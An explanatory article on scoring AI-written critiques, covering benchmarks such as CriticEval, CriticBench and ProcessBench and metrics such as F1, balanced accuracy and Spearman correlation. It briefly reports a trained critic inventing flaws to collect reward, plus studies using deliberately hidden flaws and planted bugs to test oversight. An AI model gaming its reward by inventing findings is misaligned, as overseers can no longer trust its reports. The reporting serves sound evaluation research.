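# How to Score AI-Written Critiques: Objective Metrics and Grading by GPT-4 and Later Models

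## Critiques and the two ways of scoring them

In research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a critique is a text that assesses an answer, pointing out what is wrong and often suggesting a fix. Its writer, called the critic, can be a person or a model. The answer might be a translation, a summary, a proof or code, and the critique might run from one line to several paragraphs. Since about 2022, researchers have trained models specifically to write critiques, and they have had to work out how to tell good critiques from bad ones. This is harder than marking the answers themselves, because even when an answer is simply right or wrong, as with a sum, a critique of it can be partly right.

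Definitions of a critique vary in breadth. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to write comments in ordinary language that point out a flaw in an answer. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) defines the underlying skill as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, also count the rewritten answer as a kind of critique. It is less confusing to use "critique" only for the text about the answer, and to treat the corrected answer as something made with its help.

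### What critiques are for

The most direct use of a critique is to give it to a model with the original answer and ask for a better version. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the rewritten summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft. How much the critiques helped overall is less clear, because in those experiments a rewrite with a critique beat one without only when the model first picked the most helpful of several critiques, and small models hardly gained at all.

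Later systems use the method much more heavily. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model keeps a pool of 64 draft proofs for a hard problem, writes 64 critiques of each, and revises the best drafts using critiques that found faults. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

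Critiques are also used to train models. In the same project, the critic reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The proof-writing model then learns by trial and error to get higher scores. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) instead trains the critic, rewarding it when the revised answers are better than the originals.

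Critiques can also help people who check AI work and cannot catch every flaw by themselves. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, paid reviewers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. When the writer of a summary had hidden a flaw on purpose, reviewers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar approach on computer code with a critic called CriticGPT. Reviewers who had its help wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, but also included more imaginary bugs and petty complaints.

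*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic now in routine use. It reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. When it comments on a change at OpenAI, the author then alters the code in 52.7% of cases.

What makes a critique good depends partly on its use. Trębacz and colleagues define the value of a comment this way: the chance that it is right times the loss it would prevent, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. For a busy programmer the last two terms are large, so a critic that leaves out doubtful comments is worth more than one that flags everything. During training, where no human has to check each comment, they accept a critic that raises more false alarms. The same critique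 could therefore deserve different scores in the two settings.

### The parts of a critique

A critique can be half right, as a small example shows. Suppose the question is how much 12 pens cost at £2 for a pack of 3, and the answer under review is "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs; 4 × 2 = 6, so £6". The division is correct, but 4 × 2 is 8, so the pens cost £8. Three critics comment on this answer.

| Critique | Text | Right verdict? | Finds the real flaw? |
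|---|---|---|---|
| A | "wrong: 4 × 2 is 8" | Yes | Yes |
| B | "wrong: there are only 3 packs" | Yes | No |
| C | "4 × 2 should be 8, but the answer is correct overall" | No | Yes |

A critique can have up to four parts, though many lack at least one. The verdict is the final label, which marks an answer as right or wrong or, if the critic is comparing two answers, identifies the better one. The rating is a number for the answer's quality, such as the "3 out of 7" that A might add. The explanation gives the reasons. The suggested correction repairs the answer, as A and C both do when they replace 6 with 8.

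The parts of a critique can contradict each other. C gives a correction, followed by a verdict that the answer needs none. B's verdict is that the answer is wrong, but its explanation, if true, would make the answer right, because three packs at £2 each cost £6.

The pens critiques are invented, but real critics produce the same mismatches. Shao and colleagues first trained their critic on its score alone. The reward was 1 minus the gap between the critic's score and a human expert's score for the same proof, so a critic that gave 0 to a proof the expert had also marked 0 received the full reward, whatever flaws it listed. They saw that such a critic could make up flaws without losing any reward, much like critique B, so they added a second model to check that the flaws existed.

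A result from McAleese and colleagues is closer to critique C. Alongside their critics, they trained classifiers that only judge whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The parallel is loose because the verdict and the explanation came from different models, but the result suggests that a model can point out a flaw that a similar model misses when asked only for a verdict.

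Saunders and colleagues deliberately trained their models on four separate tasks: answering yes or no to whether an answer has flaws, writing a critique of the answer, judging whether a given critique is valid and helpful, and rewriting the answer to address the critique. When asked for a critique, the model had to produce one even if the answer was perfect. Its verdict on the answer was the probability it gave to "yes" on the question about flaws.

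### CriticEval's two columns

Scores for critiques are usually called either objective or subjective, and CriticEval uses both. Lan and colleagues built this benchmark, a fixed collection of test items, to compare models as critics. It covers nine tasks: translation, summarising, question answering, general chat, avoiding harmful replies, mathematics worked in words, mathematics worked as a program, and coding with and without the results of running the code. Each task starts from about 100 questions. For mathematics and coding, the researchers kept only questions that some fairly large models had failed, since easy questions yield few flawed answers to criticise. They collected answers from a range of models and sorted them into low, medium and high quality, and added some fully correct answers because those are hard to critique well.

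By their count the benchmark holds 3,608 textual items and another 2,892 that call only for a number or a label. (The task-by-task breakdown in their appendix adds up to 5,972, somewhat short of the 6,500 those figures imply.)

The items fall under what the paper calls four critique dimensions.

| Dimension | What the model under test produces | Objective score | Subjective score |
|---|---|---|---|
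| Feedback | A rating and a written assessment of one answer | Correlation with human ratings | GPT-4's mark, 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | A preference between two answers, with reasons | Accuracy | GPT-4's mark, 1 to 10 |
| Correction | A revised answer | Pass rate (mathematics and code only) | GPT-4's mark, 1 to 10 (the other five tasks) |
| Meta-feedback | A rating of somebody else's critique | Correlation with human ratings | None |

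In the pens example, feedback would mean rating the £6 answer and explaining the rating. Comparison would mean judging that answer against another answer of £8, correction rewriting it, and meta-feedback rating critique B.

An objective score applies a fixed rule to the critic's output and stored labels. Correlation is Spearman's, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher the more closely the critic's ranking of the items matches the human raters'. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the critic prefers the answer with the better label. For a pair to count as correct, the critic must choose that answer both when it is shown first and when it is shown second, because models tend to favour answers in a certain position, which is known as position bias. Pass rate is the share of revised answers that match the known solution or pass the tests.

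A subjective score depends on how a grader reads the text. In CriticEval the grader is GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. GPT-4 sees the question, the answer, the critique and a reference critique, which is a trusted critique of the same answer. It explains its reasons, then gives a score. Lan and colleagues set the reference's score at 8, so a critique can score higher. GPT-4 drafted the references, and human annotators reviewed and revised them.

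The two scores can differ widely for the same critique, as one translation item shows. The English sentence mentions a suite for clarinet, violin and piano. One Chinese translation changes the clarinet to a flute, and the other changes it to a trombone and the suite to a quartet. The reference critique rates the flute version slightly higher. InternLM-7B-Chat, a small model, also chose the flute version, and would earn the accuracy point if it made the same choice with the order reversed. But its critique presented the flute as a correct translation of "clarinet", and GPT-4 gave that critique 4 out of 10.

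CriticEval also reduces each column to one overall score, and the objective score needs careful interpretation. Its three measures use different scales, so CriticEval rescales correlation from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 100 before averaging. A critic whose ratings are unrelated to the human ratings has a correlation of 0 and therefore gets 50 points for them, while a critic that never corrects an answer gets 0 points for correction. Two models with the same overall score could therefore have quite different weaknesses.

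### Three questions to ask of any score

The testing industry uses the words "objective" and "subjective" in a narrow sense. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms*, from the American testing organisation ETS, defines objective scoring as a system in which a response gets "the same score, no matter who does the scoring", because applying the rule takes no judgement. Subjective scoring is any system that requires judgement, so two scorers might give the same response different marks.

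Both definitions cover how answers are scored, but not where the answer key came from. A multiple-choice test on which of four wines tastes best would count as objective if somebody had written down the "correct" wines beforehand. CriticEval's objective column is correctly named in this sense, but the word "objective" also suggests that the scores are matters of fact, and several of them aren't.

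It helps to split this distinction into three questions: whether the standard comes from fact or opinion, whether a program, a person or a model applies it, and which part of the critique gets the score.

| Score | Source of the standard | Who applies it | What gets the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of "wrong" against the known £8 | Fact | Program | Verdict |
| Correlation with human ratings | Opinion | Program | Rating |
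| Accuracy on pairs of translations | Mostly opinion | Program | Verdict |
| Pass rate of corrected code | Fact | Program | The corrected answer |
| GPT-4's mark from 1 to 10 | Mostly opinion | Model | The whole text |
| Check for one known error | Fact | Person or model | Explanation |

Correlation with human ratings is the row most likely to mislead, because the ratings themselves depend on judgment. CriticEval's ratings of answers run from 1 to 7. GPT-4 proposed them, and human annotators then adjusted them following written guidelines. For chat answers, the guidelines cover readability, usefulness and detail, which are partly matters of taste. Rating mathematics answers also takes judgment, since a wrong answer with few and minor errors may get a mark slightly below average. The pens answer has the right method and one slip in the last step, so annotators could give it a 3 or a 2, and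 knowing the correct price of the pens doesn't determine which. A program then consistently treats whichever number they record as correct.

Ratings of critiques are even less reliable. Lan and colleagues give an example in which the question is how to detail a car, which means to clean it thoroughly. The answer includes instructions to remove the fuel tank and start dismantling the engine. The critique praises this as a detailed step-by-step guide and suggests mentioning that the car should be washed first. Three people rated the critique 6, 5 and 4, and the benchmark stores the average, 5.

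That seems generous. A critic that noticed the problem and rated the critique near the bottom would disagree with the stored label, so its correlation could fall even though it was right. This is only one item, and the annotators generally agree fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.79 between them, but the label still records only what they agreed on.

In newer work, it is harder to say who applies the standard. *EnGRICH* (2026) scores critiques of paired answers with the formula F1 = 2M / (a + h), where a is the number of separate claims in the critique, h is the number of points on a reference checklist, and M measures how much the claims match the checklist. A critique with four claims, three of which fully match points on a five-point checklist, gets 6/9, or about 0.67. Anyone who puts in the same three numbers gets the same result, so this last step is objective. But the score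 still depends on a model's reading of people's opinions, because GPT-5.5 distilled the checklist from written human feedback and also evaluates the critiques.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) prompts a model to count the matches between a critique and a set of human critiques, and also to calculate the F1 score and report it to four decimal places. That precision doesn't show whether another reader would have counted the same matches.

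The check for a known error, by contrast, is more objective than its label suggests. It counts as subjective under ETS's definition and CriticEval's because a grader has to read the critique. Yet the grader's question can be very narrow, such as whether the critique points out that 4 × 2 is 8. Critiques A and C do and B does not, and it is hard to imagine two careful readers disagreeing about that. The same readers might well disagree if asked to score critique C from 1 to 10, because it finds the flaw but still accepts the answer, and how many points it should lose for that depends on what the reader wanted the critique for.

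McAleese and colleagues ask whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim is better than one that raises two minor quibbles and gets nothing wrong. They left this question open and had reviewers rate several features of each critique separately. The reviewers were programmers with a median of five years' experience in Python. They rated whether the critique included a particular bug that a paid contractor had planted or spotted in the code beforehand, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how good it was overall. Reviewers agreed significantly more on the specified bug than on the other features, which the researchers attribute to the "more objective nature" of the question. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but disagreed less when the code had a planted bug and they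 had a description of it.

This check still requires some judgement. For example, a critique of the pens answer that reads only "check the multiplication" may or may not count as finding the error. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives a model grader the known errors in a proof and asks whether the critic found the first fatal one. The grader has to decide such cases, and its instructions include a test for reasons that are "materially wrong", but readers can differ over what is material. A narrow question also leaves most of the critique ungraded, so a critique that named the right bug and invented three more would still pass.

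Programs can score explanations as well as verdicts and ratings, provided the explanation has a fixed form. Saunders and colleagues designed tasks of this kind. For a wrong addition, the critique names one digit and its correct value, as in "Digit at index 6 should be 4". For a logic puzzle, it names a condition that the proposed solution breaks, and for a badly alphabetised list, it names two neighbouring words in the wrong order. A short program can check any of these without a grader. It could check Critique A in the same way if critics had to write only "step 2 should equal 8". Few critiques of a chat answer or a translation would fit such a form, and a person or a model has to read critiques that are written freely.

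## Scoring verdicts with accuracy, precision, recall and F1

The verdict is the easiest part of a critique to score, because a program only has to compare it with the answer key. But the choice of formula matters a lot. CriticBench, a 2024 benchmark, scores verdicts with a formula called F1, and a critic that called every answer wrong could have beaten almost every model in the main results.

### The table behind the formulas

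Suppose a critic gives verdicts on 100 answers to sums like the one about the pens, and 40 of the answers are wrong. The critic calls 30 answers wrong and is right about 24 of them.

| | Answer is wrong | Answer is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic says "wrong" | 24 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) | 30 |
| Critic says "right" | 16 (false negatives) | 54 (true negatives) | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

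"Positive" means the critic reports an error, as a positive medical test indicates a disease. The usual scores all come from these four numbers.

| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct | (24 + 54) / 100 | 0.78 |
| Precision | Share of "wrong" verdicts that are correct | 24 / 30 | 0.80 |
| Recall | Share of wrong answers that the critic catches | 24 / 40 | 0.60 |
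| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) | 0.69 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. A critic that flagged one of the 40 wrong answers, and nothing else, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.025. The ordinary average of those is 0.51, but F1 is 0.05.

Accuracy is misleading when one kind of answer is much more common than the other, which researchers call class imbalance. If only 5 of the 100 answers were wrong, a critic that approved everything would have an accuracy of 0.95 but a recall and F1 of 0.

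F1 also has a gap, since it leaves out the 54 right answers that the critic correctly approved. Its formula is 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The result therefore depends on which class counts as positive. If "the answer is right" were the positive class, the same verdicts would give an F1 of 0.83 instead of 0.69.

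### Two benchmarks called CriticBench

Two research groups each released a benchmark called CriticBench. The earlier one, from *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, avoids class imbalance by including equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Its 3,234 answers are to questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The researchers picked wrong answers that looked convincing, such as the most common wrong result for a mathematics problem, or code that passed most of its tests but not all.

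With an even split, plain accuracy works well. A critic that flips a coin gets 50%, and so does one that always gives the same verdict. PaLM-2-L, the largest PaLM 2 model, got 54.14% on the coding questions, which is close to guessing.

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), the later benchmark, is the one with the F1 problem. It has 3,825 answers to questions from 15 datasets, which cover mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, coding and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Eight models wrote the answers, and 17 models critiqued them. Overall, 51.63% of the answers are wrong, but the share varies widely between tasks.

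Lin and colleagues chose F1 partly because of this imbalance and partly because they saw problems with the alternatives. Good human grading is expensive. GPT-4 makes mistakes and has biases, and a benchmark that uses it as the grader can't sensibly test it as a critic.

GPT-4 did help make the answer key, though. A program first compared each answer with the known solution, GPT-4 then judged it too, and people settled the disagreements. This caught some errors. In a multiple-choice question about two machines that make yo-yos, the model worked out 120 minutes but chose option C, which reads "36 minutes". The program marked this as right because C was the correct letter. In a coding question about words whose length is a prime number, the code checked only for lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 7, so it would drop an 11-letter word, but none of the tests included one.

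In both cases GPT-4 disagreed with the program, and the human reviewers agreed with GPT-4. Where GPT-4 and the program agreed, the process didn't require a human check, so any mistakes they shared could have stayed in the key. That might have helped GPT-4 a little when it was scored as a critic.

GPT-4 had the best result, an F1 of 86.04 on a scale of 0 to 100, when its prompt included a few worked examples of critiques. The next best model under the same conditions, Mixtral-8×7b, got 63.98. The paper's score for random guessing is 50.80.

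### Scoring well without reading the answers

That baseline is correct for a coin, but a coin isn't the best a critic can do without reading. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, and suppose a critic flags a share q of them at random. Its precision will be p, since its flags land on wrong answers only as often as wrong answers occur. Its recall will be q. So

F1 = 2pq / (p + q).

With p = 0.5163 and q = 0.5, this gives 0.508, which matches the paper's baseline. But F1 keeps rising as q rises, so the best blind strategy is to flag everything. This sets q = 1 and gives F1 = 2 × 0.5163 / 1.5163 = 0.681, or 68.1 on the paper's scale.

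Only GPT-4 reached 68.1 with worked examples in the prompt. Auto-J and UltraCM, two models trained specifically to write critiques, scored 65.29 and 61.11. The only other score above 68.1 in the main results table is GPT-3.5's 69.94, from a prompt that asked for a verdict without an analysis.

The other models weren't necessarily guessing. GPT-3.5 scored 59.88 with worked examples, and it may well have done so by assessing the answers. But a critic that flagged 71% of answers at random would get the same score, and F1 alone doesn't distinguish the two. Lin and colleagues take scores above the 50.80 baseline as a sign that a model has some ability to critique, although a model can pass that baseline just by flagging more than half of the answers at random.

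The score for flagging everything also changes with the share of wrong answers, so F1 scores on different tasks aren't comparable. In the table below, the last two columns are the paper's results, and the column for flagging everything is calculated from the formula.

| Task | Answers that are wrong | F1 for a coin | F1 for flagging everything | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.5% | 57.1 | 79.9 | 62.0 | 92.6 |
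| Coding | 62.9% | 55.7 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 91.4 |
| Common sense | 44.0% | 46.8 | 61.1 | 50.2 | 71.6 |
| Symbolic puzzles | 34.5% | 40.8 | 51.3 | 64.5 | 90.8 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 34.0% | 40.5 | 50.8 | 46.2 | 63.5 |

GPT-3.5 has similar scores on mathematics (62.0) and symbolic puzzles (64.5). Flagging everything would score 18 points higher than GPT-3.5 on mathematics but 13 points lower on the puzzles.

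F1 can also underrate a critic, as the results for Vicuna-13b, a small chatbot model, show. It flagged 22.04% of the answers when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 4.8% when the prompt also asked for an analysis. Its F1 fell from 40.99 to 11.84. Both scores are below the coin's, which suggests that the model is worse than random guessing.

Going by the published figures, Vicuna's precision was about 0.69 and its recall about 0.29 under the first prompt. Under the second, its precision was about the same, at 0.69 or 0.70, but its recall fell to 0.06. Flagging answers at random would have given a precision of 0.52, so Vicuna's flags were somewhat informative under both prompts, and about equally reliable. The change of prompt mainly made Vicuna flag fewer answers.

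A critic that flags so rarely cannot get a good F1 here, however reliable its flags are. If every flag in that 4.8% had been correct, Vicuna's F1 would still have been only about 17. At 22.04%, perfect flags would have given it just under 60, still less than the score for flagging everything. F1 in this experiment therefore partly measured how readily the models gave the verdict "wrong", which a small change in wording can shift.

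### Balanced accuracy and its limits

The simplest fix is balanced accuracy, which scores the critic separately on wrong answers and right answers, then averages the two scores. The critic in the first example caught 60% of the wrong answers and approved 90% of the right ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. A blind critic that flags a share q of the answers will catch q of the wrong ones and approve 1 − q of the right ones, so its balanced accuracy is always 0.5, whatever q is and however many answers are wrong.

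By this measure, Vicuna-13b scores about 0.57 under the first prompt and 0.52 under the second. These scores seem to describe more fairly a weak critic that does slightly better than chance.

Another option is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the table:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TN stands for true negatives. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts, around 0 for guessing and −1 for verdicts that are always the reverse of the truth. For the critic in the first example it is 0.53. *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it alongside F1 to test models that guide a search by judging possible next steps in a solution. With both scores multiplied by 100, random guessing gets an F1 of 50 and a Matthews coefficient of 0 on that test, while GPT-4o gets 84.7 and 69.5. The coefficient is almost exactly twice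 the F1 score minus 100 for every model tested, so it adds almost no new information here, but it puts guessing at zero, where readers would expect it.

A critic with good balanced accuracy can still give mostly false warnings when faulty work is rare. Suppose the critic from the first example reviews 1,000 pieces of work, of which only 50 are faulty. With the same recall and false-alarm rate as before, it will catch 30 of the 50 and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.75, but its precision has fallen from 0.80 to 0.24, so about three out of four warnings are false. People who have to read the warnings will care more about precision. Balanced accuracy is therefore better for comparing critics across datasets, while precision, measured on a realistic mix of good and bad work, is better for deciding whether to put one into use.

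### ProcessBench and the first wrong step

A bare verdict can also be correct by luck or for a bad reason. Critique B of the pens answer has the verdict "wrong" because it miscounted the packs, and it would get full credit on either CriticBench. Requiring the critic to locate the error makes the test stricter without a human reader.

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for mathematics, using 3,400 solutions divided into numbered steps. The critic must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is no error. Critique B would now fail because its objection is to the division, and the mistake is in the multiplication. Critique C would also fail because its overall verdict is that the answer is correct. Only the first error counts, because it is often unclear whether a later step is "wrong" if it follows correctly from an earlier incorrect number.

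Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for errors in each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth checked it, until three gave the same result. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but probably removes many of the hardest cases to judge.

Their work also showed that correct final answers can be an unreliable sign of correct solutions. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on school-level problems, and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. A benchmark based only on final answers would have labelled all of these solutions correct and penalised any critic that found the mistake.

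The main score is again called F1, but its formula differs from CriticBench's. Zheng and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must name the step with the error, and its accuracy on sound solutions, where it must answer −1. A critic that rejects every solution or approves every solution scores 0, because its accuracy on one of the two groups is 0. A critic that chose at random among nine steps and "no error" would score about 10.

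The results for OlympiadBench, another of the four problem sets, show why the harmonic mean is a good choice. The last column gives the ordinary average for comparison.

| Critic | Flawed solutions: first error found | Sound solutions: approved | F1 (harmonic mean) | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.1% | 99.1% | 4.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% | 1.5% | 2.8 | 17.0 |
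| GPT-4o | 45.8% | 58.4% | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 92.6% | 54.6 | 65.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4% | 54.6% | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| o1-mini | 80.2% | 95.6% | 87.2 | 87.9 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B approves nearly every solution and finds almost no errors, yet its ordinary average would be close to GPT-4o's. This is because finding the exact step with an error is much harder than saying "no error", so a model can easily average 50 by approving everything. Llama-3.1-8B does the opposite and reports errors in nearly every correct solution. The harmonic mean gives both models scores near zero.

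F1 still combines two numbers into one, and sometimes the separate numbers are more useful. QwQ-32B-Preview has a slightly higher F1 than Qwen2.5-72B, but it objects to 45% of sound solutions, against 7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B would probably be the better critic for a programmer who has to check each complaint. QwQ might be the better choice during training, when false alarms do less harm.

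Scores also depend on how the models are run. The researchers ran the open models, including QwQ, eight times on each solution and took the most common verdict, but they gave GPT-4o only one attempt. Averaged over all four problem sets, QwQ scored 71.5 and GPT-4o scored 61.9, and the paper describes QwQ as competitive with GPT-4o. With single attempts, reported in an appendix, QwQ averaged only 49.1. The best model in the study, o1-mini, scored 87.9 with one attempt.

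All of these results date from December 2024. In 2026, researchers were still using the benchmark, chiefly to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of writing a critique. To get a verdict from such a model, they pick a threshold and treat the first step that scores below it as the error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.5. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) instead chooses, for each model, the threshold and method that give the highest F1 on the school-level problems, as Zheng and colleagues did for models with this kind of score. A fixed threshold can make a model look worse than it is if its scores tend to be high or low, so it helps to check which method each paper used before comparing results.

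*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also finds that models trained on carefully labelled data do better on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained at large scale on labelled steps, is the best overall of the models compared, and a model trained on automatically guessed labels has a very low F1.

Some newer papers make the scores easier to interpret. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones as separate metrics alongside F1. The name "F1" still causes confusion, because in a paper about critics it may not mean the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses both ProcessBench and PRMBench, whose final score is the ordinary average of two F1 scores, one for solutions with errors and one for solutions without.

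### Choosing between two answers

When the critic compares two answers, class imbalance is less of a problem, but position bias can distort accuracy in either direction. If the better answer comes first in 60% of the pairs, a critic that always chooses the first answer gets 60% accuracy without evaluating either answer.

CriticEval removes this advantage by giving credit only when a critic picks the better answer in both orders. A critic that always picks the first answer never earns a point, because its choice changes when the answers are swapped. A critic that guesses at random between two labels has a one-in-four chance of being right both times, so it scores 25% on average.

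In practice, the score for guessing can be lower, because the prompt Lan and colleagues show for this test also lets the critic say that neither answer is significantly better. A critic that picked at random among the three options would be right both times on one pair in nine, or about 11%.

GPT-4-turbo got 57.33% under this rule and Llama2-7B-Chat got 5.33%. These scores aren't directly comparable to ordinary accuracy, where guessing gets 50%, because they count only pairs the model judged correctly in both orders. GPT-4-turbo may have judged the remaining pairs wrongly in both orders or in only one, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 79% if each order were scored separately. For Llama2-7B-Chat the range is 5% to 53%, so it may have chosen by position, or said too often that neither answer was better, rather than preferred worse answers.

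The two-order rule makes models look especially bad on hard tasks. The average score for all the models was 37.12% on summaries, but only 7.72% on pairs of programs where the critic could see the results of running the code. Random choice would score 11%. A critic that can't tell two programs apart has little basis for choosing except their order, and the rule takes away all the points it would otherwise get by luck, so a score below 11% doesn't show that the models understood nothing about the code.

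The rule also favors some systems over others. Lan and colleagues tested reward models, which give each answer a number. If a reward model scores each answer separately, the order of the pair can't affect its choice, so even one that gave out random numbers would get about 50%. On that assumption, UltraRM-13B's 54.67% is only slightly better than chance, though Lan and colleagues describe such results as impressive. GPT-3.5-turbo got a lower score, 40.67%, but that is far above what it could get by guessing.

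## Scoring ratings by their correlation with human scores

Unlike a verdict, a rating can be nearly right. If people gave an answer 6 out of 7, a critic that gave it 5 came much closer than one that gave it 1, but accuracy would count both as wrong. Researchers therefore usually measure the correlation between the critic's ratings and the human ones across a large set of answers. However, a critic can have a perfect correlation without matching a single human rating, and the same critic's correlation can be high or low depending on which answers the researchers include.

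### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

There are three common coefficients, and all of them run from −1 to 1. Pearson's, written r, measures how close the ratings come to a straight line on a graph of critic against human. If x is the human rating, y is the critic's, and a bar marks an average, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Subtracting the averages removes any constant difference between the critic and the humans, and the division removes any difference in how widely they spread their ratings.

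Spearman's coefficient, ρ, replaces each rating with its rank and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. It keeps the order of the answers and discards the size of the gaps between them. When there are no ties it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's two ranks.

Kendall's coefficient, τ, also uses only the order, but it compares the answers in pairs. To calculate it, take the number of pairs that the critic and the humans put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. A τ of 0.6 with no ties means they agree on 80% of pairs. τ is usually lower than Spearman's ρ for the same data, so comparing one paper's τ with another's ρ is a mistake.

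Suppose people rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three critics rate the same answers.

| Critic's ratings | Average error | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 7 | 0.75 points | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.5 points | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The first critic rates every answer three points too high but still scores 1 on all three correlation measures. The last critic has the smallest errors and the lowest correlations. The first critic is as good as a human at picking the best of the four answers. But if a program published every answer rated 5 or more, it would publish three answers using that critic's ratings and none using the human ratings.

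Real critics, which many papers call "judges" when they rate answers, have this fault too. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models with human raters. Llama-3-8B's ratings were 23.0 points too high on average, with a Pearson correlation of 0.275, and Qwen2.5-7B's were 9.5 points too high, with a correlation of 0.340. Subtracting 23 points from each of Llama's ratings would correct the average but leave the correlation at 0.275. The paper reports the average error separately because correlation doesn't detect it.

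### CriticEval's two rankings

Lan and colleagues multiply their Spearman correlations by 100. For ratings of answers, GPT-4-turbo scored 63.54, the open model InternLM2-20B 58.61 and GPT-3.5-turbo 51.44. Qwen-14B's 14.32 and Qwen-7B's −8.09 were not statistically significant, meaning that critics with no ability could quite easily have got such scores by luck. For ratings of other critiques, five of the 13 models in the main results had correlations that weren't significant, including InternLM2-20B (3.95), even though it was second best at rating answers.

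Human annotators scored 67.69 on the answer-rating task, only about four points higher than GPT-4-turbo. This comparison may slightly favor GPT-4-turbo because GPT-4 drafted the labels.

Spearman's coefficient can also show how far CriticEval's objective and subjective columns agree. The table ranks the 13 models by both overall scores.

| Model | Objective score | Rank | Subjective score | Rank | d² |
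|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 72.55 | 1 | 7.81 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.83 | 2 | 5.89 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 58.93 | 3 | 6.45 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen-72B | 58.48 | 4 | 6.01 | 4 | 0 |
| InternLM2-20B | 56.61 | 5 | 6.20 | 3 | 4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.49 | 6 | 5.75 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.93 | 7 | 5.39 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama2-70B | 48.50 | 8 | 5.06 | 10 | 4 |
| InternLM2-7B | 46.52 | 9 | 5.66 | 7 | 4 |
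| Llama2-13B | 44.54 | 10 | 4.71 | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen-14B | 41.58 | 11 | 5.35 | 9 | 4 |
| Llama2-7B | 34.89 | 12 | 4.22 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen-7B | 34.87 | 13 | 4.63 | 12 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 30, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 30) / (13 × 168) = 1 − 180/2184, or about 0.92. Of the 78 pairs of models, 69 are in the same order in both columns, which gives a τ of 0.77.

Much of this apparent agreement comes from comparisons that are easy to get right. Any reasonable score would put GPT-4-turbo above Llama2-7B, and the more such pairs of models a list contains, the higher the correlation. The five models just below GPT-4-turbo are the same in both columns, but among them ρ is only 0.30. They lie within 4.3 points of each other on the objective score, while the full list covers almost 38 points. The bottom seven cover 16 points, and their ρ is 0.71. The two columns rank Claude-instant-1 and GPT-3.5-turbo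 in opposite orders.

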